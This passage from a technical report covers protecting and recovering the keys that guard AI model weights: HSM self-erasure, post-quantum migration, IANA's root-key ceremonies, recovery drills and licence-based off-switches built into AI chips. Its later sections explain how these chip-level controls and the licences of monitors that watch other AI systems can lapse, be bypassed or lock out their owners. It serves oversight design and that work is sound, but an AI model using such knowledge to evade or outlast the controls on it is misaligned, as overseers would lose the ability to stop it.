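Suppose an HSM has a 1% chance of a false alarm each year and a 0.01% chance of a real attack, and that every alarm erases the keys. There are then about 100 false alarms for each real one. With no other copy, erasing the keys makes sense only if theft would be more than 100 times as bad as permanent loss. With a tested copy, a false alarm causes perhaps a day's outage, and erasure is nearly always the better choice. These numbers are illustrative, but attacks on tamper-resistant hardware are probably much rarer than faulty cooling.

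Erasure also gives a saboteur an easy way to deprive a laboratory of its model. The saboteur can trigger the HSM's defences without having to defeat them, possibly just by heating the room.

Before a laboratory lets a device erase itself, the following should exist in another building, on a separate power supply:

- a copy of every decryption key in the device, which staff have recently used to decrypt something;
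- for each signing key without a backup, a spare key pair that the relevant machines already trust;
- a compatible device that can load the copies;
- the smart cards, PINs and instructions for loading them, none of which depend on the erased device;
- the encrypted data keys and files.

The laboratory can leave out the copies for a model if it has decided in advance that it would rather lose that model than have it stolen.

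AI chips are a simpler case than HSMs because they usually hold only temporary copies. If one chip erases itself during training, the laboratory loses the work since the last saved checkpoint. A cooling failure, however, could make every chip in a room erase itself. If the staff had already lost the key to the stored weights and were trying to copy the weights from a running server, they would lose their last chance to recover them. A chip that erases its permanent identity key may also never be able to prove its identity to other machines, which would make it useless inside the enclave.

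Staff should not immediately reload the keys into a device that has erased them. If the alarm was real, an intruder may have modified the device and be waiting for staff to reload the keys. Staff should instead restore service on the spare, keep the first device for examination, and replace the keys if the intruder might have obtained any of them before the erasure.

### Changes with a deadline

A laboratory cannot always choose when to migrate. When a manufacturer discontinues an HSM, spare devices and security fixes become harder to get. A backup from one manufacturer's HSM often loads only into another of the same make, so an intact backup can become useless when the last compatible device fails. The laboratory should buy a spare as soon as the manufacturer announces the end of sales, and start moving the data keys while the old HSM still works.

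Organisations now face a much larger migration, because governments want them to replace today's public-key methods before a quantum computer can break them. An executive order in June 2026 moved the US federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms.

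AI has made the change more urgent. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards, which rest on different mathematics. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, but their remedy is to switch to those standards, which suggests that the problem is in today's public-key methods.

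Outsiders cannot check this assessment while the findings are secret. The NSA and two other US government bodies reached a similar one after consulting the companies, saying that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". This wording is narrower than the companies', and an attack too expensive to use widely might still be worth using against a leading model's weights. The companies seem to see some urgency, since they have brought their migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

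The new algorithms may need replacing too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a quantum-resistant signature scheme, though it affected no system in production. A few days before the joint statement, Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind two NIST standards, ML-KEM, which sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA, which signs messages. According to Otto, Anthropic said the method did not break either standard in practice but left the company "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. NIST (2026) examined the results and remained confident in its standards.

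A laboratory in a hurry is more likely to skip a step and lock itself out. NIST asked organisations to act with "both urgency and care" and to start with high-risk and critical systems. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also wanted organisations with sensitive data to speed up, but advised most users to take a measured approach. According to Otto, the NSA's advisory starts with an inventory of public-key algorithms and a plan for equipment that cannot be updated. A laboratory would therefore add the algorithm to each key's entry in the inventory.

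Signing keys should be changed first. A device accepts a new trust anchor because the old key has signed the update that installs it. Once attackers can forge the old key's signatures, the device can't distinguish the laboratory's updates from theirs, and staff may have to visit each device or replace it. If a key is permanently wired into a chip, it may be impossible to change.

If the algorithm protecting stored data is broken, the data becomes easier to steal, but the owner can still decrypt it with the old key. The owner loses access only by discarding that key, or the software that uses it, too soon. Data keys on backup drives that travel or are held by outside custodians most need new protection. Data keys encrypted with a 256-bit symmetric cipher can probably wait.

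During the transition, a laboratory can protect a data key with both an old public-key method and a new one. A hybrid scheme combines the methods so that opening the data key takes both private keys. This is safer against theft, because an attacker has to break both algorithms, but losing either private key causes a lockout. The laboratory can instead encrypt two copies of the data key, one under each method, so that either private key is enough to recover it, but then an attacker needs to break only the weaker method.

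If each private key has an independent 2% chance of loss, the hybrid scheme has about a 4% chance of lockout and the two separate copies have a 0.04% chance. For weights worth stealing, the hybrid scheme is still the better choice, because the laboratory can reduce its risk of lockout by backing up both private keys as a single package. Storing the keys together preserves the scheme's purpose, which is to protect the weights if one of the algorithms has a flaw. The laboratory should treat the package as one key and split it into shares.

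## Rehearsing recovery before it is needed

Moving to new hardware forces a laboratory to test its keys. Between migrations, a smart card can fail or a holder's phone number can go out of date without anyone noticing, so a laboratory needs to rehearse recovery on a schedule. The best public record of such practice is for the key that signs the root of the internet's domain name system. Its operators normally use it on camera four times a year, but twice in 2020 they could not follow their usual procedure.

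### The key at the top of the domain name system

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A server called a resolver, which an internet provider usually runs, looks up names for its users. Attackers can send false answers, so many operators sign their DNS records, and each level of the system authenticates the keys of the level below. The root key is at the top, and resolvers that check signatures use its public half as their trust anchor, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. IANA operates the key as part of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names.

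The root key signs only a short list of public keys. Some of these belong to the company Verisign, which uses the matching private keys to sign the root directory itself, so the root key can stay offline between ceremonies. Verisign sends IANA the keys for the next calendar quarter a month or two before each ceremony, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). Each signature lasts at most 21 days. If IANA stopped supplying new signatures, resolvers that check them would eventually reject every answer, just as a chip stops working when its usage licence runs out.

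IANA has a full set of equipment at each of two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has two HSMs and two safes. One safe holds the HSMs and a laptop, and the other holds deposit boxes containing the smart cards that activate the HSMs. Each site also has seven crypto officers, who are volunteers from outside ICANN and Verisign. Each officer has a metal key to one deposit box, and three of the seven must be present to activate an HSM.

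IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card and publishes it, so IANA relies on the safes to protect the cards. A secret PIN would give some protection if someone stole the cards, but people who use a card once or twice a year might well forget it.

A separate group of seven people holds recovery shares. Encrypted backups of the root key are kept in sealed, numbered bags in the equipment safes, and any five of the seven shares can decrypt them. The holders would need to use their shares if the HSMs at both sites failed. In *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, IANA expects them to be able to reach a ceremony 48 to 72 hours after an announcement. They must send evidence every year that they still have the cards holding their shares, and bring the cards in every five years for testing or renewal.

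The yearly evidence shows that a holder has the card, but not that the card works. If each card has a 2% chance per year of failing unnoticed, there is about a 2.3% chance that three or more will fail within five years, which would make the backups unreadable. Yearly tests would reduce that to 0.03%.

IANA also has 12 vetted substitutes, but replacing someone can still take time. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky, who held one of the recovery shares, died in April 2021, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists his successor only from 2022.

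### The safe that would not open

On 11 February 2020, the day before Root KSK Ceremony 40 in El Segundo, workers were replacing the locks on both safes because the manufacturer was discontinuing that type. They replaced one lock, but the other failed and its safe would not open. Kim Davies, IANA's head, said in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) that this was the first time in ten years that a ceremony had needed rescheduling.

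The manufacturer's remedy for a failed lock was to drill it out. One of the crypto officers wrote in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that the job was supposed to take a few hours but took two days. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* reported 20 hours of drilling, with staff taking turns to guard the room. Three officers were able to stay in town and held the ceremony on the evening of 15 February.

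DNS service continued without interruption because IANA did not need the ceremony's signatures until the quarter that began in April, about six weeks later.

IANA also considered moving the ceremony to Culpeper, where the equipment was ready. But each officer can act at only one site, as a speaker explained in ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021), so IANA would have had to bring in three of the seven Culpeper officers. A laboratory with a second site should check that its key holders can use the equipment there too.

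### Signing when nobody could travel

Two months later, the equipment worked, but the pandemic kept the officers from travelling. IANA had planned to hold the April ceremony in Culpeper but moved it to El Segundo, near its staff. The officers for that site lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the eastern United States.

Four officers wrapped their deposit-box keys in opaque material, sealed them in tamper-evident bags and posted each to a different member of staff. The staff wore protective clothing to open the boxes, while the officers watched by live video and took part through a private chat. IANA had also considered drilling the boxes open but, after February, preferred to have the keys posted.

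Murphy (2020), in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*, reported that signature checks would have begun to fail in July if no ceremony was held. ICANN's last resort was to stop signing the root and ask resolver operators everywhere to switch off their checks.

To avoid facing the same problem three months later, staff made nine months of signatures at once. IANA's rules normally forbid signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead, but IANA had changed them on 7 April, 16 days before the ceremony, to allow extra signatures in an emergency. In November it added rules for storing the extra signatures until each came within the 180-day limit.

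Both workarounds weakened security. During the ceremony, ICANN's staff physically held everything they needed to use the key, so the outside officers could object but could not stop them. The early signatures also covered keys that Verisign would not use for months. If a thief had stolen one of those private keys along with its signatures, resolvers would have accepted the thief's forgeries until the signatures expired.

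IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) still allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes, on film, if the officers cannot attend or send their keys in time. The officers can therefore witness and delay access, but their absence cannot lock IANA out. If a laboratory needs outside holders to be able to block use of a key, it should give them shares of the key itself.

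### Replacing the root key

The ceremonies test whether IANA can use its private key, and replacing that key also tests whether millions of resolvers outside ICANN's control will accept the new one.

IANA publishes the new public key in the list that the old key signs. A resolver with automatic updates trusts the new key after seeing it there for 30 days. IANA then starts signing with the new key and later revokes the old one.

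For the first replacement, IANA published the new key on 11 July 2017 and planned to switch to it on 11 October. Nobody had used the automatic update on the live root before. Some resolvers had recently become able to report which keys they trusted, and in late August Verisign told ICANN that 6 to 8% of those reporting still had only the old key. Those resolvers could not have looked up any names after the switch. ICANN postponed the switch in September. According to CircleID, the planners had made sure from the start that they could back out, and there was no urgent security reason to change the key.

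ICANN used the extra year to look for operators who were not ready, with limited success. About 80% of those it tried to reach had not replied by December 2017. It also had little data, because only 27,084 of about 4.2 million resolvers, or roughly 0.6%, reported their keys.

By August 2018 ICANN thought the switch might affect as many as two million people. Five of the 22 members of its security advisory committee wanted another delay to collect better data. The majority thought waiting was riskier, partly because more networks were starting to check signatures and a later switch could disrupt them.

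ICANN switched keys on 11 October 2018. It had agreed in advance how much disruption would justify reversing the change, and its *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported nothing close to that level. APNIC's *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018) quotes ICANN as having heard of only two internet providers whose outages might have been related. The majority's decision turned out well, though the dissenters were right that ICANN made it with poor data.

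The next replacement took eight years. The pandemic disrupted the ceremonies, and IANA abandoned a key it had made in 2023 because the manufacturer was discontinuing the HSM, according to slides from NOG.FI, a Finnish network operators' group. IANA made another key in 2024 and published it on 11 January 2025, giving resolvers 21 months to accept it. In July 2026 ICANN said more than 95% of reporting resolvers had accepted it.

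IANA switched to the new key on 11 October 2026, as planned. Four days later ICANN announced that the change was complete but said it had received reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major outage in the first days. One administrator reported undelivered email on servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system, and one router owner found that the firmware included only the old key. IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

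### What kept the key usable

| What helped | What it costs in security | How a laboratory can limit the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A second site, which let IANA move the April 2020 ceremony near its staff | Another building for a thief to enter | Protect both sites equally, and keep enough shares away from each |
| Time in hand, which covered the broken safe and the 2017 postponement | Signatures made early can outlast the safety of the keys they vouch for | Make only as many as a realistic delay requires, and store them securely until needed |
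| A permitted way to break in | Staff can get past a lock or an absent holder | Require two people, film them and notify the other holders |
| Published scripts, which let people far away follow each step | An attacker can study the procedure | Give the scripts to deputies and auditors, but not to the public |

Both sites are in the United States, so a single government could close both. The Register reported that IANA would consider whether sites abroad would help or create new security risks.

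If IANA lost the root key and every backup, it could still generate a new key and publish a new trust anchor. Many resolvers might fail until their operators installed the new anchor, but the system would eventually recover. A laboratory that lost the key to its retired weights could not decrypt them with a new one, so it has more reason than IANA to test its backups.

### A drill for one model

Suppose a laboratory has a 3-of-5 key and a backup of the two-terabyte model at a second site. A full drill could run like this:

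1. The coordinator draws lots to choose two key holders who will be absent. The usual administrator and the person who wrote the instructions also stay away.
2. The remaining staff collect the printed instructions, a spare HSM, and computers that have never held the model. They cut the network link to the main site.
3. They compare the hashes of the encrypted pieces with the signed list.
4. The three available holders load their shares into the spare HSM, which rebuilds the key-encryption key internally and releases only this model's data key.
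5. Staff decrypt the package and compare the hash of the readable weights with the one they recorded when they stored the model.
6. They start the model and run the test prompts that they stored with it.
7. They erase the weights and keys from the test equipment, and two people sign the record.

The computers in step 2 need the same protection as those that normally run the model. If the model comes from a Weight Enclave, the test has to take place inside another enclave.

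Even with identical weights, the answers may differ slightly because computers round each sum. A machine that keeps two significant digits calculates 1.0 + 0.04 + 0.04 as 1.0 if it adds from left to right, because each 0.04 is lost in rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.1. Different chips may add numbers in different orders, and a small difference can change which word the model chooses.

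The laboratory should store the probabilities that the model gave to likely next words, as well as its answers. Before retiring the model, staff can run it on two kinds of chip and use the difference in these probabilities to set a tolerance for recovery tests. A mismatched tokenizer will usually produce a far larger difference.

Staff should time each step separately. Reading two terabytes from a disk at 200 megabytes a second takes about 2 hours and 47 minutes, but finding three people and getting them into a vault may take longer. Staff should also list everyone they could not reach and everyone who came but could not act, with the reason, such as an expired badge or a broken card.

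### When a drill has failed

The laboratory should set its criteria before the drill, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse a bad result. Commenters objected that ICANN's plan for its next root key replacement, which will also change the type of signature, did not define what would trigger a change to its schedule. ICANN promises in *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) to publish those criteria.

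| Measure | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file | At least one good copy of every piece | Any piece damaged in every copy |
| Readable weights | Hash matches exactly | Any difference |
| Test answers | Probabilities within the agreed tolerance | Larger differences |
| Time | Within the limit for that asset, such as 30 days for retired weights | Over the limit |
| People | All three remaining holders can act | The team needs an absent holder |
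| Instructions | The team uses only what is written down and supplied | Someone calls the author or connects to the main site |
| Clean-up | Staff account for every share, drive and copy | Anything is missing |

A drill should count as a failure if it succeeded only because someone remembered an unwritten step. If one of the three holders taking part cannot act, the coordinator should call in the two absent holders that day and replace the faulty share. If anything is missing after the drill, the laboratory should treat it as possibly stolen.

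If a recovery drill fails, nobody should erase an old key, scrap an HSM or delete another copy of the model until the team has fixed the problem and repeated the drill successfully.

### How often to test

Most tests do not need to bring the key and the weights together. For retired weights, this is a reasonable starting schedule:

| Test | How often | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Holders prove that they have their shares | Monthly | Nothing secret |
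| Staff check the hashes of stored files | Every three months | Nothing secret |
| The coordinator calls holders and deputies without warning | Every six months | Nothing secret |
| Three holders decrypt a practice file | Every six months | Their shares are in one place |
| Staff talk through breaking into a safe or losing the main site | Yearly | Details of the procedure |
| Staff restore a real model | Yearly, and after changing the HSM or encryption software | Shares and readable weights are in one place |

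The practice file contains random data, but its data key is encrypted with the same key-encryption key as the data keys for the real weights. Decrypting the file tests the holders, their shares and the hardware security module (HSM) without exposing any weights. If different people attend each time, two sessions a year can cover all five shares.

Full restoration drills have diminishing returns. Suppose a backup has a 4% chance each year of becoming unusable without anyone noticing, the laboratory has a 2% chance each year of needing it, and each drill adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of theft. Over ten years without tests, the backup would be unusable about 18% of the time on average. Yearly drills with prompt repairs would cut that to about 2% and lower the yearly chance of permanent loss by about 0.32 percentage points. Yearly drills are therefore worth holding unless theft would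 be more than about six times as bad as permanent loss.

Monthly full drills would lower the chance of loss by only another 0.04 points and add 0.55 points to the chance of theft. The drills would make sense only if loss were about 15 times as bad as theft. For a dangerous model, even a yearly restoration may be too risky. The laboratory can instead use a practice file, check the hashes, and decrypt a one-gigabyte piece of the model to confirm that its data key works.

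There appears to be no sound public figure for how often untested backups fail, so a laboratory should replace the 4% with its own results as they accumulate. It will need many results, because even twenty successful restorations in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14% at the 95% confidence level. A laboratory with several retired models should restore a different one each year.

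### Keeping drills from causing a theft or a lockout

A drill brings together people and equipment that the laboratory normally keeps apart, often on a date that many staff know. The coordinator should tell people only what they need to know, and the holders should travel separately.

Drills can also teach holders to give their shares to anyone who mentions a drill. Practice requests should therefore require the same identity checks, approvals and notices as real ones, and the coordinator should not be able to waive them. Holders should refuse any request that skips a step, and drills should occasionally include such a request to test whether they do.

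Testing can damage what it is meant to check. Staff may use up a card's PIN attempts or overwrite the card, and the lock in El Segundo failed during maintenance. The laboratory should leave one complete set of backups untouched during each drill, then test it on another day after confirming that the set used in the drill still works.

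## Designing keys that authorise or stop AI systems

A system controlled by an oversight key must stop when the right people order it to and otherwise keep running. The hardest case to design for is when no valid instruction arrives because a key, a network or an office has failed.

### Stop commands and permission to continue

One kind of off-switch stops an AI system when it receives a signed command. Another lets the system run only while whoever holds the signing key keeps renewing its usage licence.

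Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue that only a licence that must be renewed is reliable for chips someone else controls. The chip's owner controls what information reaches it, so a stop command may never arrive, whereas an authoriser can let a licence lapse without sending anything. The drawback is that the licence also lapses when the authoriser is unable to renew it, for example because its building has flooded.

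A chip that needs a licence to run is fail-closed, meaning that it stops working without one. Whether that is safe depends on what the chip is doing. Railway signals turn red when they fail because a stopped train is usually safe. When the power fails, an electric lock on a fire exit opens, but the lock on a vault stays shut.

| System | If it stops without authorisation | If it continues without authorisation | Better default |
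|---|---|---|---|
| Training run for a powerful new model | The laboratory loses time and resumes from a checkpoint | A possibly dangerous model develops further without oversight | Stop |
| Model that helps a hospital decide which patients to treat first | Staff lose a tool while patients are waiting | A familiar model goes on doing a familiar job | Continue for a limited time, with a warning |
| Monitor that watches other AI systems | The other systems may run unwatched | The monitor misses an update | Continue, and stop the other systems if the monitor fails |
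| Service that renews licences | Every chip that depends on it stops in turn | An intruder may keep issuing licences | Run it on chips that need no licence, under human supervision |

Overseers rely on the last two systems themselves. If a monitor and the models it watches run on chips with separate licences, the monitor's licence could lapse first and leave the models unwatched. Overseers can avoid this by giving the monitor a longer licence, say 14 days instead of seven. A licensing service that runs on licensed chips depends on its own licences, so nobody could restart it after a long enough outage.

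Petrie and colleagues describe a "baseline ruleset", a restricted mode that a chip enters instead of stopping when its licence expires. This mode might allow any work on a small cluster, or only particular models that an authority has already approved. The hospital could then keep its approved model running, while a laboratory could not start a large training run.

The restricted mode is useful only if nobody can revoke it, but that also means nobody can reliably repair it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that fixing a security flaw in it would require the users' cooperation. The limits are also hard to set, because generous ones leave the licence with very little control and strict ones make the fallback practically useless to the hospital. A model that looked safe when the authority approved it may also prove dangerous years later. Until such a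 mode has a long record of working, a hospital should keep a second system on ordinary chips, and staff who can manage without either.

### An off-switch made of thousands of blocks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small, independent off-switches into every AI chip. Each of these "security blocks" controls a simple circuit that the chip needs, such as one that adds numbers or routes data. If someone bypassed a few blocks, the rest would still halt the chip. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

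The licence process works like this:

1. When the chip powers up, every block has a usage allowance of zero, so the circuitry it controls does not run.
2. Each block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce.
3. The chip's owner collects the nonces and sends them to the authoriser.
4. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence for each nonce and sends the licences back.
5. Each block checks its licence against its own nonce and against a public key wired into the circuit. If both match, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
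6. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the circuitry stops.

The nonce prevents anyone from using a licence twice. If a million chips had 1,000 blocks each, and every block renewed its licence twice a day for five years, they would use about 3.7 trillion licences. The chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches one from any of those licences is about one in 10<sup>26</sup>.

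The owner also can't stock up on licences for an emergency, because after a power cut each block generates a new nonce that no existing licence matches. Petrie describes another version of the block that uses a permanent counter instead of random numbers. Its next nonce is predictable, so an authoriser could sign an emergency licence in advance and leave it in a sealed envelope at a hospital. This would work only if every block on the chip used a counter. Anyone who took both the chip and the envelope would also have a working chip for as long as that licence lasted.

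For each renewal, a chip must send out a message of about 10 kilobytes, which Petrie notes may worry operators of isolated data centres. If 100,000 chips in a Weight Enclave renewed every day, the messages would total about a gigabyte a day. Sending them would take a little over two hours at one megabit per second, the hypothetical cap used earlier. At 100 kilobits per second, it would take 22 hours and leave almost no capacity for the model's answers.

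### A week of allowance

Suppose the first licence after power-up covers about seven days of normal use, and each daily renewal replaces the day just used. The remaining allowance then stays between six and seven days, so if the authoriser's service fails, its staff have at least six days to restore it.

The daily renewals have to be small, because each licence adds to the allowance instead of resetting it. If every renewal added a full seven days, a chip would have about two months of allowance left after ten days, and the overseers could no longer stop it within a week.

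Now suppose the authoriser's service fails just after a renewal and stays down for ten days.

| Day of the outage | Chip with steady power | Chip that loses power on day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days left | 7 days left |
| 3 | 4 days left | Stops at once, with nothing left |
| 7 | Stops | Still stopped |
| 10 | Restarts with a new licence | Restarts with a new licence |
| Time lost | 3 days | 7 days |

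If the service had failed just before a renewal, the chip with steady power would have stopped on day 6 and lost four days. Either way, a ten-day outage stops every chip in normal use.

Restarting chips with no allowance protects well against theft, because a thief has to unplug a chip to take it. But it makes a power cut during a renewal outage much worse, and a storm or regional blackout could cause both at once. Routine maintenance restarts also stop chips during an outage. If 1% of chips restart each day, about 6% will have stopped by day 6, before the first full allowance runs out. Operators should therefore postpone all planned restarts as soon as renewals fail.

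The allowance counts operations, so a chip running at half its normal load would take 14 days to use it up. The extra time helps a lightly used hospital system, but it also delays overseers who are trying to stop a chip by withholding its licence. If they can get into the building, they can cut the power, and the chip will not run again without their approval.

### If every authorisation key is gone

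Petrie warns that an attacker who destroyed every key for generating licences would permanently disable the chips. An accident that destroyed the keys would have the same result. In the example, most chips would keep running for about a week, giving their owners time to save their work and move it to chips that need no licence. After that, the chips would be unusable, though physically undamaged.

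The proposal lists backups and hardware security modules (HSMs) against the destruction of keys. Against theft, it lists HSMs again, a quorum of key holders, and different keys for different batches of chips. Longer licences are its answer to a broken network. Each remedy affects both risks:

| Remedy | Effect on lockout | Effect on theft |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted backups in several places | Lowers the risk, if the key to the backups also survives | Gives a thief more places to try |
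| HSMs | An HSM can break or erase itself, so it needs a backup | Makes the key much harder to copy |
| A quorum of holders | Lowers the risk if there are spare holders, and raises it if everyone must take part | Lowers the risk considerably |
| A different key for each batch | One lost key stops only one batch, but there are more keys to lose | One stolen key exposes only one batch |
| Longer licences | Allow more time for repairs, but cannot replace a lost key | Leave a misused chip running for longer |

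Giving each batch of chips its own key makes losing a key more likely but limits how many chips each loss stops. Suppose an authoriser divides its chips into 20 equal batches, each with its own 3-of-5 key and the 0.12% yearly chance of lockout calculated earlier. The chance of losing at least one key in a year rises to just over 2%, but each loss stops only a twentieth of the chips. Losing all 20 keys would be extremely unlikely, as long as they have different holders or at least different storage sites. A hospital should also buy chips from several batches, so that one lost key cannot stop all of them.

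Lengthening the licence from seven to 30 days would give the authoriser nearly a month to recover from an outage. It would not help a thief who has to unplug the chip, but overseers who wanted to stop a chip in a building they could not enter would have to wait a month.

An earlier proposal, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), required that attackers be unable to delete the keys that authorise updates, and suggested standard methods of protecting private keys. It also listed a stolen or deleted key among the failures that still needed research.

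### A public key that nobody can change

In Petrie's main design, the public key is part of the physical pattern that the factory prints on the chip, so software cannot alter it. The alternative is to write the key after manufacture into memory that can be written only once, but someone could then write the wrong key, by mistake or on purpose.

Because the public key is wired into the chips, neither a thief nor the owner can replace it, so an owner who lost the only private key would have to buy new chips.

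A designer can wire in a second public key before manufacture. The chip could accept a licence signed with either private key, or it could require both. If each private key is split 3-of-5 among separate holders, with the same odds as before, the yearly risks are:

| Design | Lockout | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 0.12% | 0.008% |
| Either of two keys | 0.0001% | 0.016% |
| Both of two keys | 0.23% | Under 0.000001% |

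Designing chips to accept either of two keys nearly eliminates the risk of lockout but doubles the risk of theft. This trade-off is worthwhile for most chips, as long as the second key stays offline in a different organisation's care. However, nobody can revoke the second key, so if a thief obtains it, the chips will accept the thief's licences for as long as the chips work.

Three wired-in keys would let the owner permanently disable a stolen key without giving the thief the same power. Any one key could sign a licence, but blowing the fuse that disables a key would take an order signed with the other two. A thief with one key could then issue licences only until the owner blew its fuse. With only two keys, each able to disable the other, the thief could disable the owner's key and take sole control.

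The signature method can fail as well as the key. Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, which a large quantum computer could break. The paper therefore recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use quantum-resistant signatures and some that share a secret key with the authoriser.

Every block in the mixture has to permit its part of the work, so, as in the design that requires both keys, a thief has to defeat every method and the authoriser has to keep every key. The shared secrets also take up far more space than a signing key. If each of 1,000 blocks on a million chips had a different 32-byte secret, the authoriser would have to protect and back up 32 gigabytes of secrets.

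### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The American armed forces have faced the same conflict since the early 1960s. They want nuclear weapons to work whenever the president orders their use, and never otherwise. A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. If the code were missing when the president ordered the weapon's use, the lock would block that too.

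President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in NATO's stockpile in June 1962, after members of Congress found some of the weapons in Europe very lightly guarded. Commanders kept the codes away from the weapons and planned to send the codes with the order to use the weapons. Later models took six or twelve digits and, like the USB drive that holds Stefan Thomas's bitcoin, locked up after a limited number of wrong tries. In 2001 Sandia National Laboratories, which designs much of the weapons' electronics, completed a system for changing the codes without exposing them.

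The government can recover from a mistake with a weapon's codes because it owns the weapon and employs technicians who can take it apart and repair it at a maintenance facility. Technicians can't repair a finished chip in this way, because the public key is wired into it and can't be changed.

The best-known story about the codes is disputed. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlock code to eight zeros until 1977 because it worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorised one. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. No public document appears to settle the matter. The behaviour Blair describes is at least plausible, since anyone who expects to be blamed for a lockout has a reason to weaken the lock.

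Another story concerns the card that a president uses to prove their identity when giving a launch order. The card does not unlock the weapons. Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that President Clinton's card was missing for months around 2000. An officer was supposed to inspect it every month, but White House staff kept saying the president had it and was busy. Robert Patterson, an officer who carried Clinton's emergency briefcase, described a loss in 1998 instead. If Shelton is right, the monthly check failed because the officer accepted the staff's word instead of seeing the card.

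For decades American missile submarines had no such locks, because an attack might have left nobody able to send the crew a code. The United States thus made bombs on foreign bases fail closed, because theft was the greater worry there, but let submarine missiles fail open because it worried more about losing contact with the crew. Since the late 1990s, American crews have needed a code from outside the submarine to open a safe that contains a launch key. British crews can still launch without a code from shore.

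An authoriser can make the same distinction between chips in a foreign data centre and chips that run its own emergency systems. The comparison with weapons is weaker in one respect, because a chip needs its licence all the time, whereas a locked weapon does no work on an ordinary day, so failing closed disrupts almost nothing. On the other hand, an authoriser that renews licences daily would discover a lost signing key within a day, while the loss of a weapon's code might go unnoticed for years because nobody needs to use it.

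### Who should hold the keys

Petrie's proposal does not specify who the authoriser should be, but mentions domestic regulators and groups of countries as possible candidates. Petrie and colleagues consider options ranging from the chip's owner acting alone to a quorum of states.

A company can renew licences quickly and has engineers who understand the chips. But a laboratory that licenses its own chips is overseeing itself, and a chipmaker may go bankrupt or receive orders from a government. A state is more likely to last and can be held accountable by courts and voters. But its control over licences would let it shut down a critic's chips or put pressure on another country whose hospitals and companies had bought them, so foreign buyers would have good reason to avoid the chips.

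Sharing control between several countries reduces this danger, but how much depends on how many of them must approve a chip's licence. If a licence from any one of five countries is enough, a chip stops only when all five refuse, so no country can cut off another, but each can keep any chip running against the wishes of the rest. If all five must sign, any one country can stop every chip by refusing, and losing a single key would also stop them all. If a majority must sign, the chips stop when any three countries refuse or lose their keys.

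*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats changes to the chips' rules separately from permission to keep running. In its basic arrangement, every approving state must sign a change, which gives each a veto. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, such as three months, unless a majority extends it.

The extension is meant to prevent a veto from shutting down all the chips. Without it, they would lock if the current version expired before states agreed on the next one. A state that would suffer less from a shutdown could demand concessions in return for its signature. This threat would be most serious from a state that had found a way to free its own chips from the rules.

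A majority vote reduces the leverage an approver gains by withholding an extension, but with only three approvers, any two can still block it and make demands of the third. Letting a single state extend the current rules would prevent this, but that state could then agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for itself. *International Security Applications* suggests using signing devices that number everything they sign and will not sign conflicting versions, although the details still need research.

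It also gives the opposite argument, that the veto is desirable. If advanced AI could endanger everyone, each major power may be entitled to halt its development. The argument is more persuasive if the veto covers only chips used for research and lets chips that run existing services keep working in a restricted mode. A dispute between governments would then pause new training without cutting off services that hospitals use.

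A lost key can cause a deadlock that negotiation cannot end. If five states must all sign any rule change, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of losing its key, the chance that at least one loses it is about 5% each year and 40% over ten years. After that, a majority could keep extending the old version, but nobody could change the rules, even to fix a security flaw or accept a replacement key.

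*Technical Options* describes a more flexible scheme in which a set number of parties can approve an update, and an update can change who may sign the next one. Four of five states could then replace the fifth's lost key, but they could also expel it, so a major power is unlikely to accept the scheme. Each state can instead keep its veto and split its own key into shares, with enough spares to make a loss very unlikely. The agreement should require this, because one country's carelessness would affect all the others.

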